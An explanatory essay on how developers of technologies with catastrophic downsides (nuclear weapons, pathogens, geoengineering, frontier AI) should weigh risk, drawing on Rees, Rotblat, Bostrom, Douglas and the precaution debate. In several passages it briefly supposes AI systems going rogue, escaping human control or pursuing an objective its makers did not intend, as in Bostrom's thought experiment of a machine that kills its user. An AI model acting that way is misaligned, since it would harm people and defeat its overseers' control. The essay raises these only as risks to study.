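# Responsible development of technologies that could cause a catastrophe: principles for developers, and who answers for the risk

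## What makes a technology's downside catastrophic?

Most technologies do only local damage when they fail, but a few could harm people all over the world in a single failure, including people who never used them or agreed to the risk. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example. Newer ones are engineered viruses, schemes for cooling the climate and the most capable AI systems. The developers of such a technology are the people and organisations that create it, as distinct from those who pay for it, use it or regulate it. Responsible development concerns how much risk developers may impose on others, how carefully they must work, when they should stop, and who answers for the harm if they are wrong.

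### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury or damage. Risk is the likelihood of such losses over a given period. A deadly virus in a laboratory freezer is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on how likely it is to escape, how many people it could reach (exposure) and how easily it would harm them (vulnerability).

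A technology has a catastrophic downside if one of its possible failures would kill or harm people on a global scale or be impossible to undo. The extreme case is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), distinguishes this from global disasters that humanity could endure, such as a world war with conventional weapons. Bostrom's definition also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. That part is harder to agree on because it depends on what one thinks humanity ought to become.

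Risk in this sense depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, some of the bomb's physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) still counts the test as an existential risk, because the people deciding could act only on what they knew. He compares this to a dark cave that might hold a hungry lion. The cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell, even if it turns out to be empty. A good outcome therefore does not show that the decision was good.

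### Why boilers became safe

Exploding steamboat boilers killed an estimated 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848, but steamboats also became much safer. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, calculated that deaths per million person-miles on the western rivers fell from 1.15 in 1830 to 0.04 in 1860. Starting in 1830 exaggerates the decline, because a single explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed some 60 people that year. But the rate still fell about fifteenfold from 1825, when it was 0.60.

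The Memphis disaster prompted the federal government to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, where a team blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. Practical fixes came from experience with the boats. Most explosions happened at or near a dock because the pump that fed the boiler ran off the drive shaft. When the boat stopped, so did the pump, but the fire kept burning and the water level dropped. A new pump that kept working at the dock came into wide use shortly before 1852, when Congress passed its second boiler safety law. Langlois and colleagues credit that law with a sharp initial drop in explosions, but they argue that boilers were already getting safer. However much regulation helped, making boilers safer took repeated explosions, each of which left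 plenty of people alive to study the wreck and try something else.

Surgery followed a similar path. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) pooled 87 studies covering more than 21 million general anaesthetics. Deaths around the time of an operation fell from 10,603 per million before the 1970s to 1,176 per million in the 1990s and 2000s, even though later patients were sicker before surgery. Deaths due to the anaesthetic alone fell from 357 to 34 per million, but only in more developed countries, so even millions of cases to learn from did not ensure that safer practice spread elsewhere.

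In *Dark Material*, the astronomer Martin Rees (2006) argued against a blanket ban on risky innovation because it would have prevented the use of both boilers and surgery. But he added that the worst conceivable boiler explosion harms only the people nearby, while some modern experiments could have global effects if they went wrong, which is a reason for more caution now than in the age of steam. Bostrom argues that we have no opportunity to learn from errors with an existential risk, so we have to take precautions first.

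I would put it slightly less absolutely, since global reach and irreversibility spoil the learning in different ways.

Survivors of a pandemic can learn from it, though nobody would choose to learn that way, but extinction would leave no one to learn. Small-scale tests can supply some of the missing experience, as the quarry boilers did, if the small case behaves like the large one. Whether it would is in doubt for a new pathogen or an AI system more capable than any before it.

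### Accident, misuse and unintended behaviour

Bostrom gives the example of researchers in Australia who were trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally made a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, though Bostrom reports a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

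The researchers soon published their work, so others could misuse information from the accident to cause harm deliberately. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quotes a scenario by the American judge Richard Posner in which terrorists create an incurable, vaccine-proof smallpox and release it in major airports.

A disaster could also happen without broken equipment or malice, if a system competently pursued something its makers did not intend. In a 2002 thought experiment, Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example illustrates the gap between an instruction and the intention behind it, but it is not a forecast of how a real system would fail.

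The distinction matters because each route requires different precautions. A sealed laboratory protects against leaks but does much less to stop an employee who wants to carry a sample out, and vetting employees does nothing about a machine with the wrong objective. The routes also overlap in practice. States build nuclear arsenals on purpose, and keeping them on high alert creates a risk of accidental war. The physicist Daniel Holz, interviewed in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026), says that the risk from AI is generally "AI plus something else", such as cyberattacks or the command of nuclear weapons.

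### Six technologies compared

How open these routes are depends on the technology.

| Technology | Who could build it | How visible the work is | Whether anyone could reverse a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States with enriched uranium or plutonium | High | Not after a detonation, though states can dismantle unused warheads |
| Particle colliders | A few large, mostly public laboratories | Very high | Operators can switch off the machine, but could not stop the feared reactions |
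| Engineered pathogens | Potentially a small group or one skilled person | Low | Not once the pathogen spreads; vaccines and quarantine can limit it |
| Mirror-image bacteria (hypothetical) | At first, only specialised laboratories | Low, unless the researchers publish | Probably not, if the cells could grow in the wild |
| Stratospheric geoengineering | One country, perhaps a smaller group | High | Partly: the particles fall out, but a sudden stop brings rapid warming |
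| Frontier AI | A few companies with very large computing budgets | Mixed: data centres are easy to see, the work inside them is not | A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but cannot recall copies that others hold |

Nuclear weapons are in some ways easier to control because they need rare materials. The Future of Humanity Institute worried in 2014 that newer technologies would lack any such bottleneck. That worry persists for pathogens. Rees tells Feder that one can detect a state building a nuclear weapon, "but a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen". The worry has so far been only half right for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because training such a system takes enormous amounts of computing power but copying a finished one takes far less.

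Colliders are at the other extreme. The disasters people fear from them include a tiny black hole that swallows the Earth and a bubble of altered vacuum that expands at the speed of light. Bostrom concedes that these seem impossible on the best current theories, but adds that physicists run the experiments because they do not fully know what will happen. Mirror-image bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in known life. The fear is that immune systems and natural predators, which recognise molecules by their shape, would fail to keep them in check.

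Of these technologies, frontier AI is changing fastest. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose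 from 13% to 35%. Success rates vary by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the independent evaluator METR, finds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### The great downside dilemma

Dangerous technologies are hard to refuse when refusing means giving up their benefits. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes a gamble that greatly improves the human condition if it works but may end civilisation if it fails. Baum compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A healthy and comfortable person declines, but someone sick and broke, with few years left, might find the game attractive.

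Stratospheric geoengineering would cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles drop out after about five to ten years, according to Baum, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic interrupted the work, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without geoengineering, harming a population already in crisis. Baum thinks this double catastrophe might even cause extinction, and that enduring ordinary global warming, though painful, could be the better choice. But Baum gives no final verdict, because too little is known about either course. Cutting emissions reduces both the need for geoengineering and the size of the rebound if it stops.

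Forgoing a technology can be dangerous too. Baum asks whether humanity should launch an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone if humanity would otherwise have a 60% chance of dying out from another cause. On those invented numbers, launching is safer. But anyone who wants to build something can make the same argument by overstating the dangers of a world without it. Developers also rarely have to choose between launching a technology immediately and giving it up, since they can delay or test on a small scale first.

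A deeper problem with the comparison to Russian roulette is that the player risks their own life, whereas a laboratory, company or government developing a technology could put anyone's life at risk.

### The developer's position

Steamboats are a useful contrast. Captains often owned all or part of their boats, so a captain who neglected the boiler risked losing the boat and being caught in the explosion. Langlois and colleagues suggest that boats became safer partly because ownership became more concentrated, which gave each owner more reason to train and supervise the crew. Passengers could also avoid the danger by staying ashore, but nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe.

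A developer can gain from taking a risk that is bad for the world as a whole. Suppose a project brings total benefits *B* if it works and total losses *L* if it fails. For the world, the expected benefits exceed the expected losses only if the odds of failure against success are below *B*/*L*. A developer who receives a share *g* of the benefits and bears a share *h* of the losses gains on average at any odds below (*g*/*h*) × (*B*/*L*). A purely selfish developer would therefore accept odds *g*/*h* times higher than the world should. For example, a company of 8,000 people is one millionth of a world population of 8 billion. If it bears a millionth of the losses and keeps a fiftieth of the benefits, the factor is 20,000.

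The mismatch therefore exists whenever the developer gains more than any other single party, in profit, pay or scientific credit, while the losses fall on everyone. This can be true even if users together gain far more than the developer.

The calculation leaves out some real restraints on developers. They would die in an extinction like everyone else, and few would knowingly accept a 50% chance of dying. Many also care about strangers. But a developer's fear of dying reflects the loss of only one life, and a company can't lose more money than it has.

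Developers also know more than anyone who might check them, and for now outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell them. The METR study covers public models, while a company's staff can work with systems that nobody outside has seen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) concedes that disclosing specific risks, incidents and safeguards is not enough, and that the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories.

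Markets do little to protect against global catastrophes because such protection is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid. The Future of Humanity Institute points out that even a large country would capture only a small part of the value of its own efforts, so each country has reason to do too little. Regulation faces a similar problem, because its costs fall on a few firms with strong reason to lobby against it, while its benefits are spread thinly over the whole population and over future generations, who have no say.

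## What does Martin Rees say that developers owe everyone else?

Markets and regulators leave much of the danger unmanaged, and Martin Rees wants the people who develop the technologies to manage some of it. Rees is a British cosmologist and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. In 2012, as Feder recounts, he started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He had written a book on the subject in 2003, which he titled *Our Final Century?* His publisher dropped the question mark, he recalled in a talk printed in the New Statesman (2014), and the American edition became *Our Final Hour*. The question mark better reflected his view that the century could go well or badly and that scientists have some influence over which.

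Rees listed the duties of "scientists" in the 2006 lecture *Dark Material* and has repeated the list since with small changes. In *If Science is to Save Us* (2022), he uses "science" to cover technology and engineering as well, so the duties apply to an engineer at a company as much as to a professor.

### Four duties

Rees says scientists should forgo experiments that are themselves risky or unethical. He put this most strictly in *On the Future* (2018; 2021 edition), where he tells them to avoid experiments with "even the tiniest risk of leading to catastrophe". He can hardly mean this literally, since it would close every laboratory that handles a dangerous virus. In the same book he warns against a doctrinaire use of the precautionary principle, the view that serious possible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm. And in a 2014 paper, *Existential Risks*, he discusses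 what odds of a global disaster the public might accept. The workable reading is that a chance of global disaster calls for a far stricter standard than a chance of a local accident, but not a standard of zero risk.

The next duty is to promote good uses of one's work, "commercial or otherwise", so Rees does not object to profit itself. Developers often can't start doing this until after a discovery, because nobody knows where basic research will lead. Rees said in the 2006 lecture that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, called nuclear energy "moonshine" in the 1930s, and that the inventors of the laser did not foresee its use in eye surgery. He also said that the medical uses of nuclear physics have saved more people than nuclear weapons have killed.

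Rees also says that scientists should resist dangerous uses of their work as far as they can. His example of scientists doing the opposite is the nuclear arms race. He quotes Solly Zuckerman, a longtime chief scientific adviser to the British government, who said that the ideas for new weapons came first from scientists and technologists doing what they saw as their job, not from the military. Politicians made the decisions, but Rees holds that the weapons designers share the blame. Hans Bethe, the chief theorist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, came to a similar view. In 1995 he urged scientists to stop developing nuclear weapons altogether.

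The last duty is to warn people. In 2006 this meant raising public awareness of hazards to health and the environment. Rees (2022), in *We're in a race between science education and catastrophe*, adds that scientists should alert politicians and work with the media and campaigning groups. In *On the Future*, he writes that government advisers have "frustratingly little influence" and recommends the example of outsiders such as Rachel Carson and Carl Sagan, who reached politicians through a large public audience. He also reminds scientists that they have no special credentials outside their own field.

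Anyone can meet the duty to forgo an experiment just by not running it. Whether developers succeed at the other duties depends on what politicians, customers and rivals do, which is presumably why Rees qualifies those duties with "try to" and "so far as they can".

Rees thinks academics and self-employed entrepreneurs have the greatest duty to speak out, because they are freer to do so than people who work for governments or industry. That is realistic about employees, but it fits frontier AI badly, because the people who know most about the strongest systems work for the companies that build them. On Rees's account, these employees are the least free to talk, at least until they resign, and many of the professors who can speak freely have never seen the systems.

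### The parent and the grown child

Rees defends these duties by comparing scientists to parents. We think badly of parents who do not care what happens to their adult children, even though the parents can no longer control them. Similarly, he says, scientists should care what happens to their ideas.

The analogy illustrates well that people who cannot control how their work is used should still be concerned about it. It suits the physicists of the 1930s, who published their results in journals anyone could read and then had little power over what governments did with them.

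The analogy with parents suits a company much less. Parents do not sell their grown children's services, but an AI company that runs a model on its own servers chooses the release date and the customers, sets the price, can see much of what customers do with the model, and can switch it off. An employer is a closer comparison, since we expect employers to answer for much of what their staff do at work, while few people would make a mother pay for her adult son's burglary. The parent analogy therefore sets a minimum, for people who have already lost control of what they made. Those who keep the control and the income owe more. A company that publishes a model for anyone to copy chooses to put itself in something like the parent's position.

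A scientist's responsibility for an idea also differs from a parent's responsibility for a child in who benefits. Parents look after a child for the child's sake, but ideas have no welfare, so the scientist's duty is to the people whom the idea might hurt. Fondness for one's own creation can get in the way of that duty, because someone who wants to see an idea work is poorly placed to decide whether to pursue it.

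### Against bans, fatalism and rule by scientists

Rees has never wanted to stop science. In 2006 he called it naive to try to prevent nightmare outcomes by holding back the research that could lead to them. *On the Future* gives a practical reason too. The world could give up a hazardous technology completely only if one organisation controlled all the funding, but the money comes from companies, charities and many governments. Regulation may provide "little more than a 'nudge'".

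A nudge could still affect the order in which technologies arrive, which Rees thinks may be crucial. If a very powerful AI went rogue, it would be too late to control anything else, but a highly capable AI under firm human control could help reduce the risks from biotechnology. This useful idea supports holding back powerful AI until someone knows how to control it, but it also gives AI companies a reason to hurry if they believe that they can control it and that engineered pathogens are coming anyway. Rees does not say how to tell which case we are in.

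Rees objects most firmly to fatalism, the belief that whatever is technically possible will be done somewhere, whatever the law says. In *Science may be 'running out of control'* (Rees, 2006), he calls this belief exceedingly dangerous whether or not it is true, because people who hold it give up trying to make the world safer. Rees sometimes seems half persuaded of it himself. In his 2014 paper, he fears that "anything that can be done will be done, somewhere", and compares enforcing safety rules for biology with enforcing drug laws, which has failed.

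The two positions are compatible, because "someone will eventually do it" does not imply "nothing we do matters". Suppose that 1,000 people are able to make and release a pandemic virus, and that each of them independently has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 9.5%. If leaky rules reduce the number of capable people to 100, the chance drops to about 1%. The rules have then removed about nine-tenths of that year's danger, even though a fatalist can still say they failed because 100 people remain able to do it. At 1% a year, though, the chance of a release within a century is still about 63%. On these invented numbers, imperfect rules gain a lot of time, and whether that is enough depends on what people do with it, such as developing better vaccines.

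Rees also does not want scientists to decide for everyone. In *If Science is to Save Us*, he asks them to help governments distinguish credible hazards from science fiction. But he thinks how society applies science should be decided through a debate that extends well beyond scientists, which is why he spends so much effort on public understanding of science. This seems right, because expertise in virology helps someone estimate the chance of a leak but gives them no authority to decide how large a chance other people should live with.

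### Halts, inspectors and the lone actor

Scientists have sometimes agreed among themselves to stop some research. Rees's usual example is the 1970s pause on certain gene-splicing experiments, which biologists discussed at their 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California. He expects such agreements to be harder now because the research community is much larger and more international, and commercial pressure has intensified competition. A consensus would have to be worldwide to work, because if one country imposed rules alone, its most dynamic researchers and companies would move somewhere more permissive. In 2006 he said that this was already happening in stem cell research.

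Rees argues for stronger international institutions. In *On the Future*, he suggests that nations may have to give up more sovereignty to new bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the World Health Organization. He says these bodies might oversee the responsible use of AI, among other things, and notes that countries already accept international regulation of air travel and radio frequencies. The new bodies would remain accountable to governments.

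The nuclear model is hard to extend to other technologies because it depends on having something to inspect. Rees told Tucker (2019), in *Observer*, that the International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor compliance with nuclear rules, but that rules for biotechnology and computing will be harder to enforce, much like drug and tax laws. Among the newer technologies, inspection looks most promising for frontier AI, because inspectors could at least find the data centres, whereas they would have no comparable site to look for if a skilled biologist used ordinary equipment.

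For that case the obvious remedy is to monitor people instead of buildings, and Rees has worried about this for twenty years. According to the 2014 paper, some risk from biology will remain unless societies adopt unpalatable measures "such as intrusive universal surveillance". In 2006 he doubted that even very intrusive surveillance would eliminate the risk. He argued that humanity includes a disaffected fringe and that technology gives each member of it more power, so he asked whether civilisation could protect itself without sacrificing its diversity and individualism. He told Philps (2019), in *Astrophysicist Martin Rees*, that he expects a growing tension between privacy, liberty and security. In 2026 he told Feder that he still worries about how to eliminate the risk without such surveillance.

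Rees has no solution, and nobody else has a complete one either. The four duties can only guide people with a conscience, and the person Rees fears most is someone without one. A conscientious scientist can still make that person's work harder, for example by not publishing a recipe.

### Pathogens ahead of AI

Rees ranks AI lower as a danger than many people who study catastrophe do. The nightmares he described to Feder were an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of the global networks for electricity and the internet. On the podcast Keen On America, he was "very skeptical" that AI would take over. He worried there about dependence on worldwide networks, because society could collapse within "two or three days" if an attack or a malfunction brought them down.

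One of his reasons is weaker now than when he gave it. In Digital Science's *TL;DR Shorts*, he suggests that technologies advance quickly and then level off, as spaceflight did after the Moon landings. AI may level off one day, but it was still advancing quickly in 2026, the year of the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported. OpenAI also estimated that its agents became much better at research tasks that year. Anyone who was counting on a plateau to keep the question of AI escaping human control remote needs another argument, although fast progress does not prove that it will escape.

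Rees's case for worrying about pathogens is stronger because it rests on the fact that they can be made with little equipment and are hard to detect, not on a forecast about AI. The ranking also matters less than it seems to. If an AI system helped an amateur design a virus, Rees would count the deaths under engineered pandemics, but the AI's developer would have contributed to them.

Rees's doubts seem to be mainly about a hostile takeover in the near future, and they don't mean that he thinks machines will stay limited. The 2014 paper already raises the question of whether we can be confident that they will. In a 2025 interview for The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, he describes humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence, and the episode's title attributes to him the view that we should step aside if the machines are conscious.

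### Joseph Rotblat

Rees holds up Joseph Rotblat as a model. Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Liverpool to work with James Chadwick and followed him to Los Alamos in 1944. He believed that the Allies needed an atomic bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, remarked over dinner at the Chadwicks' that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then allies, and thousands of them were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat asked to leave when it became clear, towards the end of the year, that Germany had abandoned its own bomb.

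The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier alleging that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. It included dates and conversations that Rotblat could easily disprove, and the chief conceded that it was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about Rotblat's wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, an obituary of Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

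Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of the German threat, and he later wrote about why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the end of the war, because the bomb might save American lives in Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He adds that all of these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let others decide. Those who gave the first two reasons were postponing responsibility rather than refusing it, but to a time when the bomb would already exist.

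Rotblat met the duty to forgo dangerous work by leaving, but he was made to keep silent and so could not warn anyone, and Los Alamos finished the bomb without him. His wider influence came later. He moved into medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how others would apply his work, and he helped to organise the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the good and bad uses of nuclear energy. In 1955 he encouraged the philosopher Bertrand Russell to write a manifesto on the nuclear danger, which Albert Einstein signed days before he died. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village that hosted the first one. In the 1960s the conferences gave American and Soviet scientists a way to talk when their governments had few formal channels, and Rees credits them with making it easier to reach the partial test ban treaty of 1963 and the later treaty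 limiting missile defences. It is hard to say how much credit they deserve, since both governments had their own reasons to sign. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Rotblat wanted scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath, pledging to use their talents for human benefit. Rees sounds unsure that it "would have substance", and the doubt is reasonable because physicists, unlike doctors who betray their patients, have no licence to lose. An oath might still help someone in the position of Rotblat's colleagues by giving them a public reason to refuse. Biosafety Now's *Nuclear Parallels* quotes Rotblat's further appeal for whistle-blowing to become part of the scientist's ethos, even if it leads to reprisals.

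Joseph Rotblat did not claim that conscience was reliable. Forty years after working at Los Alamos, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because people seem to abandon their morality once a war starts.

### Do scientists have a special responsibility at all?

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Robert Oppenheimer, thought that scientists were not responsible for the consequences of their discoveries. *Time* magazine quoted him in 1948: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." His fuller argument, "Scientists and Social Responsibility", began as a talk in Boston in December 1946, according to BookBrainz's *Revision #171089* (2024), and appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948. Jalloh's *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (2024) reconstructs the dispute that followed.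 Bridgman argued that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable". He thought that pressing scientists to take responsibility for the consequences of their discoveries threatened the freedom that science requires.

Bridgman had contributed to the Manhattan Project. In September 1945, a correspondent in New Mexico wrote to him about worries over the future use of "our monstrous child".

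*Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), the lecture in which the former director of Los Alamos famously said that the physicists "have known sin", partly supports Bridgman. Oppenheimer would not argue against scientists taking responsibility for the fruits of their work, but he thought this had achieved very little and never would achieve much. He said that no scientist can predict what a piece of research will do for humanity, except that sound research will produce knowledge. At worst, he said, talk of responsibility gives scientists cover to meddle in matters they know nothing about. He thought their true responsibility was to the integrity of their science and to communicating the truths they find.

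In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, the philosopher Heather Douglas replied to Bridgman that everyone has a duty not to be reckless or negligent. Recklessness usually means knowingly imposing an unreasonable risk on others, and negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Douglas asks why scientists should be exempt, and Jalloh describes two answers that she finds in Bridgman. The stronger answer is that knowledge outweighs everything else, so a discovery justifies any harm. Jalloh agrees with Douglas that this is untenable. The weaker answer is that moral duties would burden science so heavily that society would lose more than it gained. Douglas rejects this too, citing the first atomic test. Bethe and his colleagues checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and doing so did not seriously hinder physics.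 If nobody had survived to observe the result, the test would also have produced no knowledge.

Jalloh defends a narrower version of Bridgman's view, in which science is an individual's commitment to finding the truth, and only the values that belong to that pursuit, above all intellectual integrity, should count inside it. Moral and political concerns matter to the scientist as a person, but not as a scientist. This works well for deciding whether a theory is true, since nobody should want a physicist to shade the answer for the public good, but less well for deciding whether to set off the test. That decision exposes other people to the same danger whether the person pressing the button is acting as a scientist or as a citizen. Rotblat made the related point in *Beware the diabolical in the sublime* that the citizens of the republic of science are also citizens of the world.

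Douglas's standard does not require scientists to foresee every use of a discovery, which Bridgman and Oppenheimer are right to say nobody can do. Rutherford was not negligent in failing to expect Hiroshima, but the scientists at Los Alamos in late 1944 knew exactly what they were building. Under an ordinary duty of care, experts also have more responsibility than other people because they can see more of what might go wrong.

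Douglas's argument from ordinary duties supports only part of Rees's list. It supports the duty to forgo reckless experiments, and probably a duty to warn people whom one's own work endangers. It does not by itself oblige anyone to promote good uses or campaign for treaties. For those duties, Rees relies on his claim that scientists have obligations beyond those of other citizens. A reader who agrees with Bridgman that scientists have no special responsibility can therefore reject those duties and still be bound by the first two, which matter most when an experiment could kill people everywhere.

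Bridgman's argument gives companies little support. He was defending an individual's freedom to inquire, and he feared that science would come to depend on the approval of whoever paid for it. A firm that builds a product for its investors and sells it to the public is very different from the person seeking truth alone whom he wanted to protect.

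## Must developers prove safety, or must critics prove danger?

People who accept Heather Douglas's duty not to be reckless can still disagree about who has to show that a risk is unreasonable. When a technology could cause a catastrophe, whichever side has to supply the proof will usually lose, because developers can rarely prove that the technology is safe, or critics that it is dangerous, before it is built.

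### Precaution

The philosopher Hans Jonas put the burden on developers. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that the effects of modern technology are too large and long-lasting for anyone to predict well. When the possible harm is that great, he thought, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one, because humanity can live without any particular improvement but can't recover from extinction. Jonas accepted that a leader might gamble with other people's interests to escape a supreme evil, but not to achieve a better world, and he held that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity.

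The precautionary principle comes in weaker and stronger forms. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This weaker form lets governments act before they have proof, but it doesn't tell them how much to do. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and said that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

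Some weak forms use a threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses an example from the debate over AI welfare. Under this rule, people should take low-cost measures to reduce suffering in any AI system that has a significant probability of being sentient, and need take none for systems below that level. The paper objects that people cannot apply the rule with confidence if they cannot tell whether a system meets the threshold. The same objection applies to a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate.

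In decision theory, the maximin rule, which requires no probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls, who used this reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it made sense only in unusual conditions, when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and faces outcomes under the other options that hardly anyone could accept. Extinction is clearly such an outcome. It is much more doubtful that people care little about the gains, especially if the technology might cure a disease they have.

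### Counting the costs of caution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong precaution is incoherent because every option carries risks. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects, but leaves others to die of the disease it would have treated. If possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the regulator can neither approve the drug nor refuse it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the new danger and take the old one for granted. He would rather estimate the costs and benefits of each option, weight them by their probabilities and compare the totals.

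Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these, he accepts a limited form of maximin (choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad), which he calls the anti-catastrophe principle. Under this principle, regulators must still consider the costs of a precaution and check that it does not create another catastrophe. This brings him close to the more moderate defenders of precaution. They still disagree mainly about whether anyone can credibly quantify the danger.

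Weighing risks against benefits is hard for frontier AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic has weighed risks against benefits when setting its deployment standards. But the paper describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to account for harms that nobody can quantify.

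Even with good estimates, the option with the best average result may not be the most sensible. Households buy fire insurance even though they expect to pay more than they get back, because losing the house would be ruinous. Rees argues on the same grounds that society should pay a substantial premium to guard against unlikely catastrophes. This caution fits within cost-benefit analysis, as long as the analyst counts a ruinous loss as worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount.

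### Freedom to innovate

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable to humanity and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. He argues that they should rely on science instead of popular fears, consider the opportunities a restriction would destroy, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm.

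Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends a similar default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. He worries most that policy built around worst cases will prevent the best outcomes. He allows for precaution against harms that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, which would cover the release of a known pandemic virus, but hardly a danger that is still theoretical.

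Such policies overlook what the physicist Freeman Dyson called "the hidden cost of saying no". When a drug kills patients, the victims can be identified, and their families may sue. Nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a regulator had approved a drug sooner, so officials have more reason to fear a bad approval than a bad refusal. Rees borrows Dyson's phrase to warn against "undiluted" precaution. An unprecedented physics experiment may have a minute chance of destroying the Earth, but it may also have a minute chance of leading to a new source of energy. Rees thinks the question is then how the two probabilities compare.

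Thierer's default has worked well for technologies whose failures are local, such as steamboats, but it is much harder to defend when the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

### One project, three verdicts

Suppose a laboratory has engineered a harmless virus that passes from person to person and immunises everyone it infects against a disease that kills 200,000 people a year. The virus might mutate and kill 500 million people. The laboratory could release a full version, which would end the disease, or a limited version that dies out after a few infections. The limited version would prevent 90% of the deaths from the disease and is a tenth as likely to mutate in this way. These numbers are imaginary, and the table covers ten years.

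| Option | Deaths from the disease | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths in total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release nothing | 2,000,000 | None | 2,000,000 | 2 million |
| Release the limited version | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | About 500 million |
| Release the full version | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 million |

Someone who follows maximin would release nothing and accept 2 million deaths. A cost-benefit analyst would release the limited version, because it has the lowest expected total. Under Thierer's default, the laboratory may release the full version, since critics can point only to a mutation that nobody has observed. Max More might side with the analyst, because he also wants people to take probabilities into account.

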